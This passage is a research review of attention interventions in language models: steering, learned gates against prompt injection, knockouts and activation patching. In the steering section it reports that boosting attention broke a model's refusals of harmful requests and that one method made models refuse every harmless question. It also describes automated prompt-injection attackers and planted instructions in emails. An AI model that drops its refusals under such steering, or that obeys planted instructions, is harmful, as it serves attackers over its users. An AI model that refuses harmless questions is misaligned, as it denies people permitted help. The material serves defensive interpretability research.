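The warning from Pruthi and colleagues applies beyond recurrent networks. Any training that rewards an attention pattern can produce that pattern without removing the behaviour people associate with it. If a developer offers attention maps as evidence of safety, a sceptic should ask whether anything in training rewarded the patterns they show.

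### Two cases where more attention changed little

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention weights over all heads in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. They found that a token 80 positions back received 82% to 92% less attention than one 5 positions back. They wanted to know whether this decline limits what a model can use, and they hypothesized that function words, in which they included articles, prepositions and punctuation, relay context from distant tokens. To test this, they built Relay-Aware Attention, which adds a constant to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer.

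At the highest setting, attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly reflects a model's behavior rather than causing it, and that function words help through the information their vectors hold.

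The evidence for this is fairly weak. The experiments used only base models (not trained to follow instructions) with under 3.5 billion parameters, and the runs on Llama models used only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya verified the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. They acknowledge that attention sinks could have absorbed the change at longer distances, where the lack of benefit matters most.

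The size of the rise is also odd. The highest setting added 2 to each score, which multiplies a token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the softmax rescales the total. In a single head, attention to function words would then rise by as little as 16% to 24% only if they already had roughly 80% of it. Otherwise, something counteracted much of the change or the measurement missed it. Dangal and Shakya also call the effects behavioural but report them in points of "degradation", which they define as a fall in attention, so it is hard to tell how much the models' predictions changed.

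A separate experiment tested whether models whose attention declines faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each model had to choose a name from an earlier sentence over three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model whose attention fell less was better at retrieval. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what the attention figures would predict, but it seems to be what they would predict. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models improved as distance increased and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

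The second case comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested these models on questions about small objects in large photographs, where a box marks the object. In several models, a few irrelevant image tokens act as sinks and take much of the attention that goes to the image. An earlier method spreads this attention over the rest of the image, which is meant to help the model attend to the right place. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both.

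Changing the weights changed between 3% and 11% of answers but didn't make the models more accurate. One explanation is that the models already had whatever information the target's tokens could provide. Zhang and colleagues found that cropping part of the original image and showing it to the model again raised accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. The benefit was greatest when the model had first seen the image at reduced resolution. In those cases, the models seem to have lacked details that more attention to the low-resolution image's tokens couldn't supply.

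They chose where to crop by reading the attention map. Removing the sinks from the map reduced how often the crop for Qwen3-VL-8B missed the target from 78% to 10%. So with the sinks removed, attention was a good guide to the object's location, even though raising attention to that object didn't help the model.

### Steering attention towards instructions

Attention steering is the practice of raising a model's attention to chosen text while it generates a response, without retraining it. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, show that three well-known methods are variations on one operation. Suppose a head gives an instruction a total share *p* of its attention. Multiplying the instruction's weights by a factor *M* before the softmax rescales them gives a new share of

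$$p' = \frac{Mp}{Mp + 1 - p}$$

PASTA (2023) leaves the attention weights on the instruction unchanged and multiplies the others by a small constant, usually 0.01, which is equivalent to *M* = 100. It does this only in selected heads, and choosing them requires first steering each head individually on a set of trial prompts.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes SpotLight, a method that sets a target share of attention and intervenes only in heads that fall below it, so it needs no trial runs. In those heads, *M* is the target divided by the current share.

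InstABoost, the method that Guardieiro and colleagues propose, uses the same *M* in every head. They tried values from 1 to 20.

The differences are large in practice. The table applies the formula to three heads with different starting shares, using a target of 0.1 for SpotLight and a multiplier of 5 for InstABoost.

| Instruction's share before steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
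| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

PASTA removes nearly all of some heads' attention to the prompt outside the instruction. SpotLight makes its largest relative changes in heads that attended little or not at all to the instruction, some of which may have served other functions. InstABoost has most of its effect in heads that already attended to the instruction a fair amount.

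#### What the methods achieve

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of easily checked instructions such as a minimum word count, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 42% to 51%. PASTA's effect on the same test ranged from a 3-point loss to a 3-point gain. In five-turn conversations without SpotLight, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% between the first turn and the last. SpotLight cut the drop to 9.3%.

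SpotLight also helped when the highlighted text contained evidence instead of instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor raised attention to the supporting facts in a question-answering task with ten paragraphs per question, most of them distractors. The rate of exactly correct answers rose by 2 to 6 points. In the image experiment, by contrast, extra attention to the right evidence had no benefit. The question-answering test is optimistic, though, because the benchmark's labels identified the supporting facts in advance.

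A system prompt told the models to reply "I cannot answer" to harmful requests. SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and use of the exact phrase by 9.7%. The models answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous about as often as before, though Mistral 7B and Llama 70B answered slightly fewer. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised the target share, the models refused more harmful requests but answered notably fewer harmless questions. With PASTA, the models refused far too often on this test, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question.

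Increasing attention with SpotLight improved adherence to instructions about format, topic and style, but not to instructions to be helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that helpful or supportive behavior depends more on what the model can do.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct across fifteen tasks in five broad categories. The figures are average success rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

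| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting an AI persona | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Answering questions | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error, so steering had no measurable effect on question answering or toxicity. Its clearest benefit was on emotions. Both comparisons come from teams proposing a new method, and each team's method did best overall, so there is reason for some caution about the rankings.

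In the jailbreaking tasks, the model never complied with a harmful request when given the written instruction alone, but it complied 59% of the time with InstABoost. Attention steering increases the influence of whatever text it is applied to. This is useful for a developer who wants a model to keep following a system prompt, but anyone who can run an open-weight model can use the same method to weaken its refusals.

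#### Why too much steering does harm

Attention is a fixed budget, so whatever an instruction gains, the rest of the prompt loses. Guardieiro and colleagues model this as a competition between rules, some from the instruction and some from the surrounding text. If *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply at some step, then multiplying the instruction's weights by *M* increases the strength that competing text needs to override the instruction by a factor on the order of

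$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With *M* = 5, the factor is 1.4 for one instruction rule and nine competing rules, and 3 for five of each. A boost therefore protects an instruction much less when instruction rules are a small share of all the rules.

They tested the theory on a small transformer that had learned to apply logical rules, using adversarial suffixes that make the model break those rules. As the boost increased, two kinds of suffix had to be repeated more times to cause a failure, while accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This fits the theory, but the model does nothing except apply simple rules, which makes it an easy test for a theory about rules.

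The competing text includes the user's question, so the theory predicts that a strong enough boost will suppress the question too. Guardieiro and colleagues saw this happen when they asked a model to define art while a separate instruction told it to sound sad. With SpotLight's target at 0.4, the model wrote about its deep sadness and never discussed art. With InstABoost, it still answered the question at *M* = 19, near the top of the range they tried. The comparison is a little unfair to SpotLight, since Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 0.1 throughout their main tests. They had seen the same problem, and report that extreme targets make the output incoherent.

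InstABoost and Relay-Aware Attention apply the same operation to different tokens. Both add a constant to chosen tokens' scores in every head and layer, and the constants are of similar size (up to 3 for InstABoost and up to 2 for Relay-Aware Attention). InstABoost, which boosts an instruction, makes a model sound sad or abandon its refusals, while Relay-Aware Attention, which boosts tokens such as commas, does little or nothing. The models and the measurements differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the obvious explanation is that attention weights matter to the extent that the tokens contain relevant information, and a comma usually contains less of it than an instruction.

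### Learned attention gates against prompt injection

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses training to set how each head treats text from different sources, which is less crude than steering every head in the same way. The developer first labels every token as trusted (such as the user's request), untrusted (such as a web page that a tool returned) or part of the chat template (the markers that separate turns). Each head has nine gates, one for each combination of the attending token's label and the label of the token it attends to. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight before the softmax rescales the total. If a head's gate from trusted to untrusted text is 0.1, the head attends much less to the web page when processing the user's request. Another head can keep its gate open, so the model can still summarise the page.

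For Llama-3.3-70B this comes to 46,080 numbers, and training leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on pairs of responses to prompts that contained an injection. Training favoured the response that followed the user over the one that followed the injected instruction.

They then attacked the gated models with RL-Hammer, which trains a second language model to write injections by rewarding it for successful ones. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its success rate was 85% when the model had SecAlign, a leading defence based on fine-tuning, and 10% when it had gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99% undefended, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with gates.

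The gates did little damage to Llama's other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 54.8% with gates, 56.3% without them, and 16.1% with SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the SecAlign model learned patterns from fine-tuning on single-turn prompts that fail in other formats, and that gates have too few parameters to learn such patterns.

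The low attack rates may partly reflect how hard it was to train an attacker. One trained against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from. The attacker that later reached 10% had been trained against the SecAlign version. A more patient attacker could presumably do better. Shilov and colleagues also tried an attack that uses full access to the model's internals and that they had refined specifically against the gates. To succeed on half of the test cases, it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model. Someone with enough computing power can therefore still carry out such attacks.

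The method also requires a clear boundary between text the model may take instructions from and text it may not. It works for a web page the model only has to summarise, but is less suitable when a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email.

These results are the best evidence so far that changing attention can help defend against prompt injection. The gates act only on attention, so any improvement must come from changes in where heads attend. The gates also make attention maps less useful as independent evidence. Training has made some heads attend little to untrusted text whether or not an injection is present, so low attention on a map mostly confirms that the gates are working.

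### Why a lever need not be the cause

Venkateswaran and Contractor motivate SpotLight with the idea that models fail to follow instructions because they give them too little attention. The method's success shows that raising attention to an instruction can improve compliance, but it doesn't confirm that too little attention caused the original failure. Raising attention could help even if the model had given the instruction as much attention as usual and failed for another reason.

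According to the theory from Guardieiro and colleagues, a model fails to follow an instruction when competing text has more influence on its next step. The instruction may have received too little attention, or the competing text may have more influence per unit of attention, for example because its value vectors are longer. Boosting attention to the instruction can fix either problem, so the experimenter can't tell from the improvement which one the model had.

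In the jailbreaking experiments, InstABoost got Llama-3-8B-Instruct to comply with 59% of harmful requests by increasing its attention to the instruction to comply. Steering the model's activations at random, with no connection to the instruction, produced compliance 83% of the time. Many disturbances break this model's refusals, so InstABoost's success is weak evidence that the model normally refuses because it pays too little attention to the instruction.

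Results from learned gates that defend against prompt injection are similarly ambiguous. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that injections work because models mistake planted text for the user's words. The gates rely on labels that mark which text is untrusted, and a model making that mistake would lack this information. The gates could therefore work by correcting the mistake about authorship, even if misdirected attention was only the last step in the failure. They also impose a new attention pattern rather than restoring the one the model would have had without the attack, so their success shows only that some attention pattern can prevent the hijack.

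Stronger evidence would come from comparing cases where a model ignores an instruction with similar prompts where it follows the same instruction. If low attention causes the failures, attention to the instruction should be lower in those cases, and swapping the attention levels between the two sets should mostly reverse the outcomes. The persuasion experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to this because it only restored a head's attention weights to their normal values. That supports a causal claim about that head on that task in a way that a general boost in attention to the instruction can't.

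Failed interventions are just as easy to overinterpret. Extra attention to the target didn't improve answers about photographs, which suggests only that too little attention wasn't causing the errors. Some attention to the target may still have been necessary. Relay-Aware Attention may also have raised attention to the wrong words, or raised it too little at the distances that mattered.

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour can adjust its attention weights without knowing what caused the behaviour, as long as they check for side effects. But the cause matters when conditions change. A developer who believes that low attention is the whole problem might find a boost that works on ordinary prompts and expect it to keep working. If the problem is competition from other text, longer or more forceful text can prevail again, as the repeated suffixes did against the small rule-following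 model.

One useful control would be to boost attention to irrelevant text by the same amount. If compliance still improved, attention to the instruction couldn't explain it. Venkateswaran and Contractor list the effect of emphasising unimportant or adversarial text as future work.

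## Experiments that block attention between chosen tokens

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on its attention to an instruction is to block that attention and see whether the behaviour changes. The standard method is attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens while the rest of the model runs as usual.

Suppose an email assistant reads a message that contains a planted instruction, and obeys it. A researcher who suspects that the response picks up the instruction directly could proceed like this:

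1. Choose the source tokens, whose information the experiment will cut off (here, the planted instruction), and the target tokens, which will no longer be able to read them (the response).
2. Choose the layers, often a window of several neighbouring ones. Most experiments block every head in those layers.
3. Run the model, and set the score of each source token to minus infinity whenever a target token attends to it. Softmax then gives the source token a weight of exactly 0.
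4. Let softmax share out the freed attention among the remaining tokens, in proportion to what they already had. If the blocked tokens held 20% of a head's attention, every other weight grows by a quarter.
5. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run, for example by counting how often the assistant still obeys the planted instruction.

A knockout leaves the prompt unchanged. Other tokens can still attend to the planted instruction, and the response tokens can still attend to those tokens. A knockout is therefore a much narrower change than deleting the instruction. This narrowness helps show which routes information takes between tokens, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

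### What knockouts have found

The method comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly, and stopped the last token from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last token first picks up the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to extract the right fact from the subject, an order that deleting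 words from the prompt could not have revealed.

Their full account also gave MLPs the main role in gathering facts at the subject's position before those facts reach the last token. This seems to depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at that position than MLPs.

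In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used knockouts to find out why models that process images give wrong answers when irrelevant images accompany the relevant one. Adding five irrelevant images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, so failing to pick the right image was a small part of the problem.

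The team then blocked four attention routes in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers. They measured repairs on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without the irrelevant images but incorrectly with them, and damage on 4,118 questions that it answered correctly in both cases. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Blocked route | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
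| From irrelevant images to everything | 56% (54–58) | 5% (4–5) |
| From irrelevant images to text | 47% (45–49) | 5% (4–6) |
| From everything earlier to each image | 10% (9–12) | 57% (55–58) |
| From irrelevant images to the token that produces the answer | 3% (3–4) | 2% (1–2) |

Irrelevant images seem to do most of their harm by changing how the model represents the text. Blocking that route repaired about 1,090 answers and damaged about 200. An earlier method, which stops image tokens from attending to anything before them, repaired about 230 and damaged about 2,350. Part of that damage may occur because the method also cuts image tokens off from the start of the prompt, where attention sinks usually are. The uncertainty intervals are narrow, but they account only for the sampling of questions, and the blocking experiments used a single model.

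#### Choosing heads by how much they attend

Researchers can also block attention between tokens in only a few heads. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer immediately. To get an immediate answer, the chat software inserts four tokens that mark an empty thinking block. The researchers blocked the response from attending to those tokens and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards those of its thinking mode.

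In Qwen3-8B, blocking attention to the four tokens in every head closed 89% of the gap between the two modes. Deleting the tokens closed 93%, which means that little of their influence took any other route. Zhu and colleagues then blocked attention to the tokens only in the 5% of heads that attended to them most, which closed 72% of the gap. Doing the same in a random 5% of heads closed 3%.

The comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks because about 90% of heads gave the empty block less than 1% of their attention, so blocking it in a random set is bound to change almost nothing. The experiment shows that a small set of heads accounts for most of the effect, but not that attention can be used to identify which heads within that set matter. A fairer control would use the same heads and block other tokens that receive as much attention. The team also ran the models on fixed text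 instead of letting them write, so we don't know how much longer the models would have reasoned with the block hidden.

#### Blocking other routes in the same layers

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) has the best controls of these experiments, although the model it studies, Laya, is very different from a chatbot. Laya is a small classifier that reads a text, a question and a set of options, each with a name and a description. It computes each option's score from that option's marker token. When the researchers attached each name to another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name but the wrong description on 66.9% of 320 questions.

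Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2% (95% interval 12.6% to 20.7%). Accuracy on ordinary questions was 90.0%, against 90.3% without the block, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

Khan and colleagues also blocked the markers from reading the question, the text or the other options, and cut the connections between names and descriptions. In four-layer windows throughout the network, none of these changes moved the rate by more than 5.9 points. This is strong evidence because the question received about 27% of the markers' attention in the middle layers. The route from the option's own name controlled this behaviour, although the name averaged only about 12% of the markers' attention even in the six layers where it received the most.

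Attention was a reasonable guide to which layers mattered. Across 13 overlapping windows of layers, the markers' attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. But for individual heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. This doesn't contradict the result on empty thinking blocks, because removing a head removes everything it does, while blocking one route through it can matter only if the head was using that route.

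### Reading positive and null results

A positive result shows that a route mattered on the tested inputs, given everything else the model was doing. It doesn't show what information travelled along the route, what the model did with that information, or that the route accounts for the whole behaviour. For example, 44% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the irrelevant images were cut off from everything in the middle layers.

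Null results are harder to interpret, because the information can still reach the output in other ways. For example, the prompt may contain a second copy of it, as when an attacker plants the same instruction twice.

Information can also pass through other tokens. In the image experiment, blocking the direct route from irrelevant images to the token that produces the answer repaired only 3% of errors, while blocking their route into the text repaired 47%. Anyone who had tested only the direct route would probably have concluded that attention to irrelevant images was harmless. In Laya, stopping the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at 90.3%. The model can hardly classify a text without using it, so the markers must have received its content through other tokens, or through two extra layers that mix all the tokens at the end.

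A knockout can also come too late. In Laya, blocking attention to names in layers 18 to 21 reduced the name errors much less than blocking it in layers 14 to 17, because most of the relevant information had already reached the markers by layer 18. Geva and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their original paper and blocked windows of layers rather than single layers to reduce it.

For safety, the most worrying kind of null result occurs when the blocked route is active but overridden by a competing signal. Khan and colleagues also tested versions of Laya that had been trained to ignore misleading names. One of these followed the name on only 11.2% of questions, and blocking the names lowered this only to 4.7%. Blocking the descriptions in these models instead raised the rate to between 56% and 58%. Training had therefore not stopped the models from using the names, whose influence had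 been overridden by the descriptions. Similarly, a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions might still be processing them, and could follow them again if something weakened the competing signal. Blocking the planted text alone wouldn't reveal this.

### Effects that the knockout itself creates

A knockout both removes a token and amplifies the others, so either effect could cause a change in behaviour. Setting the source token's value vector to zero instead avoids the amplification, because it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

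The choice between them can greatly change the measured effect. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the two on the first token of the prompt, which behaves like an attention sink, in a model that controls a simulated robot. Blocking the token changed the robot's planned movements by a median of 0.036 in the model's normalized units. Setting its value to zero changed them by 0.238, more than six times as much. Which effect would be larger would have been hard to predict, since blocking a sink can greatly increase attention to the other tokens.

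The same team replaced the token's value with one from a different scene, and the movements barely changed (0.003). The token therefore gave the model almost no information about the scene in front of the robot, even though removing its value had a large effect. A model can depend on a token as a constant signal, so a drop in performance after a knockout doesn't show that the source tokens carried relevant information.

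Amplification matters less when the source tokens receive little attention. In the image experiment, images received 10% to 15% of the attention from the question text, and 61% to 77% of that went to irrelevant images. In a head with these average figures, the knockout would raise the other weights by at most 13%. Most of the repairs therefore probably came from removing the irrelevant content, although the other weights could have risen much more in a few heads that concentrate on images.

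A knockout can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are usually inactive. In examples they constructed, an intervention produces the behaviour the researcher predicted, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They measured such departures for three other kinds of intervention, but the concern applies to knockouts too. If an email assistant can't read any of the email in any layer, it may stop obeying the planted instruction simply because it can no longer do anything sensible.

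### Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so blocking every attention route from a token isolates it. This doesn't work in many newer models, because they also have recurrent layers that carry information between tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Jamba among the models that combine the two kinds of layer. As *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) explains, a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as each token arrives, instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. This takes less compute for long texts.

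Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the output of one common type of recurrent layer, Mamba-2, at token *t*:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Bigl(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r\Bigr)\,(C_t^\top B_s)\; x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the information stored from token *s*, $B_s$ is the key it is stored under, $C_t$ is the current token's query, and the factors $a_r$ make older information fade. Every earlier token can contribute, much as in attention, but there is no attention weight to set to zero. A knockout in the attention layers doesn't block these contributions. In principle, a researcher could also drop a source token's term from the sum, and because the terms' coefficients don't have to sum to 1, the other terms wouldn't grow.

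Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) show how much can travel this way in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave small Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models an instruction such as to answer only in French, erased the memory of either the attention layers or the recurrent layers, and then asked a question in another language. With only the attention memory left, the models could say which language the instruction had asked for, but they used it in about 1% of their answers. When only the recurrent memory was left, they kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy at using the right language, but could no longer look up an entry in a list.

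Erasing half of a model's memory is drastic enough that unfamiliar activations could explain part of this result. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention store from one prompt with the recurrent memory from another. On at least 99% of items, the facts in the answer came from the prompt that supplied the attention store, and the language came from the prompt that supplied the recurrent memory.

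In a hybrid model, blocking attention to the system prompt might stop the model from quoting its instructions while leaving much of their influence on its behaviour. The experiments covered only output language and persona in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the results may differ for safety instructions and planted commands. Still, a null result from an attention knockout in a hybrid model is not evidence that the instruction had no influence.

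Recurrent layers can also retrieve facts without later attention. Kale and colleagues gave models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They then rewrote the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer to place Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrid models, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. This usually didn't change the top answer, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead.

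Even a positive knockout result gives a less complete explanation in these models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that recurrent layers help construct the query that an attention layer uses to look something up. Blocking the lookup would show that attention was necessary, but it would miss that the recurrent layers partly determined what to look up.

### Controls for a safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that an email assistant obeys planted instructions because its response attends to them directly in layers 10 to 15. A drop in obedience when that attention is blocked would be initial evidence, but the developer should also block comparable connections in the same layers. An ordinary sentence from the same email would work as a control if it has a similar length and position and receives a similar amount of attention. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) matches its control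 tokens on attention because a random span may include an attention sink, which receives far more. If blocking attention to the ordinary sentence reduces obedience just as much, the effect isn't specific to the planted instruction.

The developer should also vary the layers. In Laya, intervening at the most effective single layer lowered the rate of name errors by 41.2 points, while intervening across the four-layer window around it lowered the rate by about 51, so several layers contributed to the effect. A knockout in every layer measures the total effect of the direct route, and deleting the planted instruction measures the instruction's total effect by any route. If deletion stops the hijack but the full knockout doesn't, the instruction must be reaching the response through other tokens or through recurrent layers.

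The developer also needs to test harmless emails, because an assistant that can no longer summarise a message isn't safe in any useful sense. If the effect shrinks when the developer zeroes the value vectors instead of blocking the attention scores, increased attention to other tokens may have caused part of the original effect.

Researchers should choose the layers using one set of attacks and report results on another. Khan and colleagues chose their components on two groups of questions and tested them on two others, where blocking names still reduced errors from 75.0% to 19.4%. They also recorded predictions in advance, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong, including the prediction that the model would read names in the first third of its layers. Because such predictions are unreliable, researchers will often have to search for the right window of layers, and the window they choose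 will tend to look better on the attacks used to find it than on new ones. For a claim about prompt injection, the new attacks should differ in kind as well as wording, because an attacker can change both.

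## Experiments that remove heads or swap their activations

A knockout cuts one route between tokens. Ablation removes a whole head's output, and activation patching replaces it with the head's output on a different prompt. Ablation and patching are easy to run but hard to interpret. Other parts of a model often compensate for a missing head, so removing an important head may change very little. Removing a head can also damage the model's performance in general, which makes the head look more relevant to a particular behaviour than it is.

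### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Suppose a drug treats a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, and its total effect includes both.

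Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to language models by treating a component of the model like the aspirin. The prompt influences the component, and the component influences the output. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined three effects of changing "nurse" to "man":

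- The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The direct effect is the change when the prompt says "man" but the researcher holds the component at the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the researcher gives the component the value it has for "man".

A component with a large indirect effect carries much of the influence of the changed word.

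Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They replaced heads' attention weights with the weights produced when "she" was changed to "he", and measured whether the model became more likely to continue as if the pronoun meant the farmer. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. This doesn't show that the other 134 had no effect, because the researchers picked the heads that raised the effect most, and many of the others reduced it. They had also dropped sentences on which changing the pronoun had a negative or small effect, which left 87 of 160.

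The heads' separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect, with a gap of at most 11.3%. For individual neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each double the ratio, their separate effects are 1 each and sum to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, which is an effect of 1,023. Testing the neurons one at a time would still have missed nearly all of their joint effect.

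Later researchers use the same three terms for the effects of changing the component itself. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines this usage formally. The total effect of removing a head is the change in output when the rest of the model can change in response. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher holds everything else at its original value, so it measures only what the head adds to the output. The indirect effect is the change that runs through later components. The terms have these meanings from here on.

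### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one crucial respect. The most studied task is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A corrupted version has the same structure but three unrelated names, so nothing in it favors "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

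A researcher can patch in either direction:

- Copying a head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity. If the model loses the answer, it needed what the head normally provides.
- Copying the activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the answer comes back, the head's activation was enough to restore it, given everything else in the model.

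In the notation of Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the share of the behaviour that a patch recovers is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

where *g* is the logit difference in each run. If it is 3 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1.2 after patching, the patch recovers 40%.

Removing a head and restoring it can give opposite results, so someone who runs only one of these tests could easily dismiss a head that matters. Suppose two heads both pass a planted instruction to the response, and either is enough to hijack the model. Removing one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the hijack back. If the hijack instead needs both heads, removing either stops it, and restoring just one does nothing.

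In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured its preference between two answer words. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted this preference. They then searched for small sets of heads for which zeroing the heads removed the shift and patching them reproduced it. Depending on how they ordered the symbols, zeroing sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, while zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%.

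Sufficiency here is a fairly weak notion, because the rest of the model still runs and may contribute much of the result. A stricter test runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything except the chosen components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that information from the clean prompt can then reach the output only through those components.

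#### What a successful patch carries

A patch can restore a behaviour without showing what information the head holds. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to handle arithmetic with clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of task from the activations of heads like these. Many researchers would conclude from such evidence that the head signals which operation to perform.

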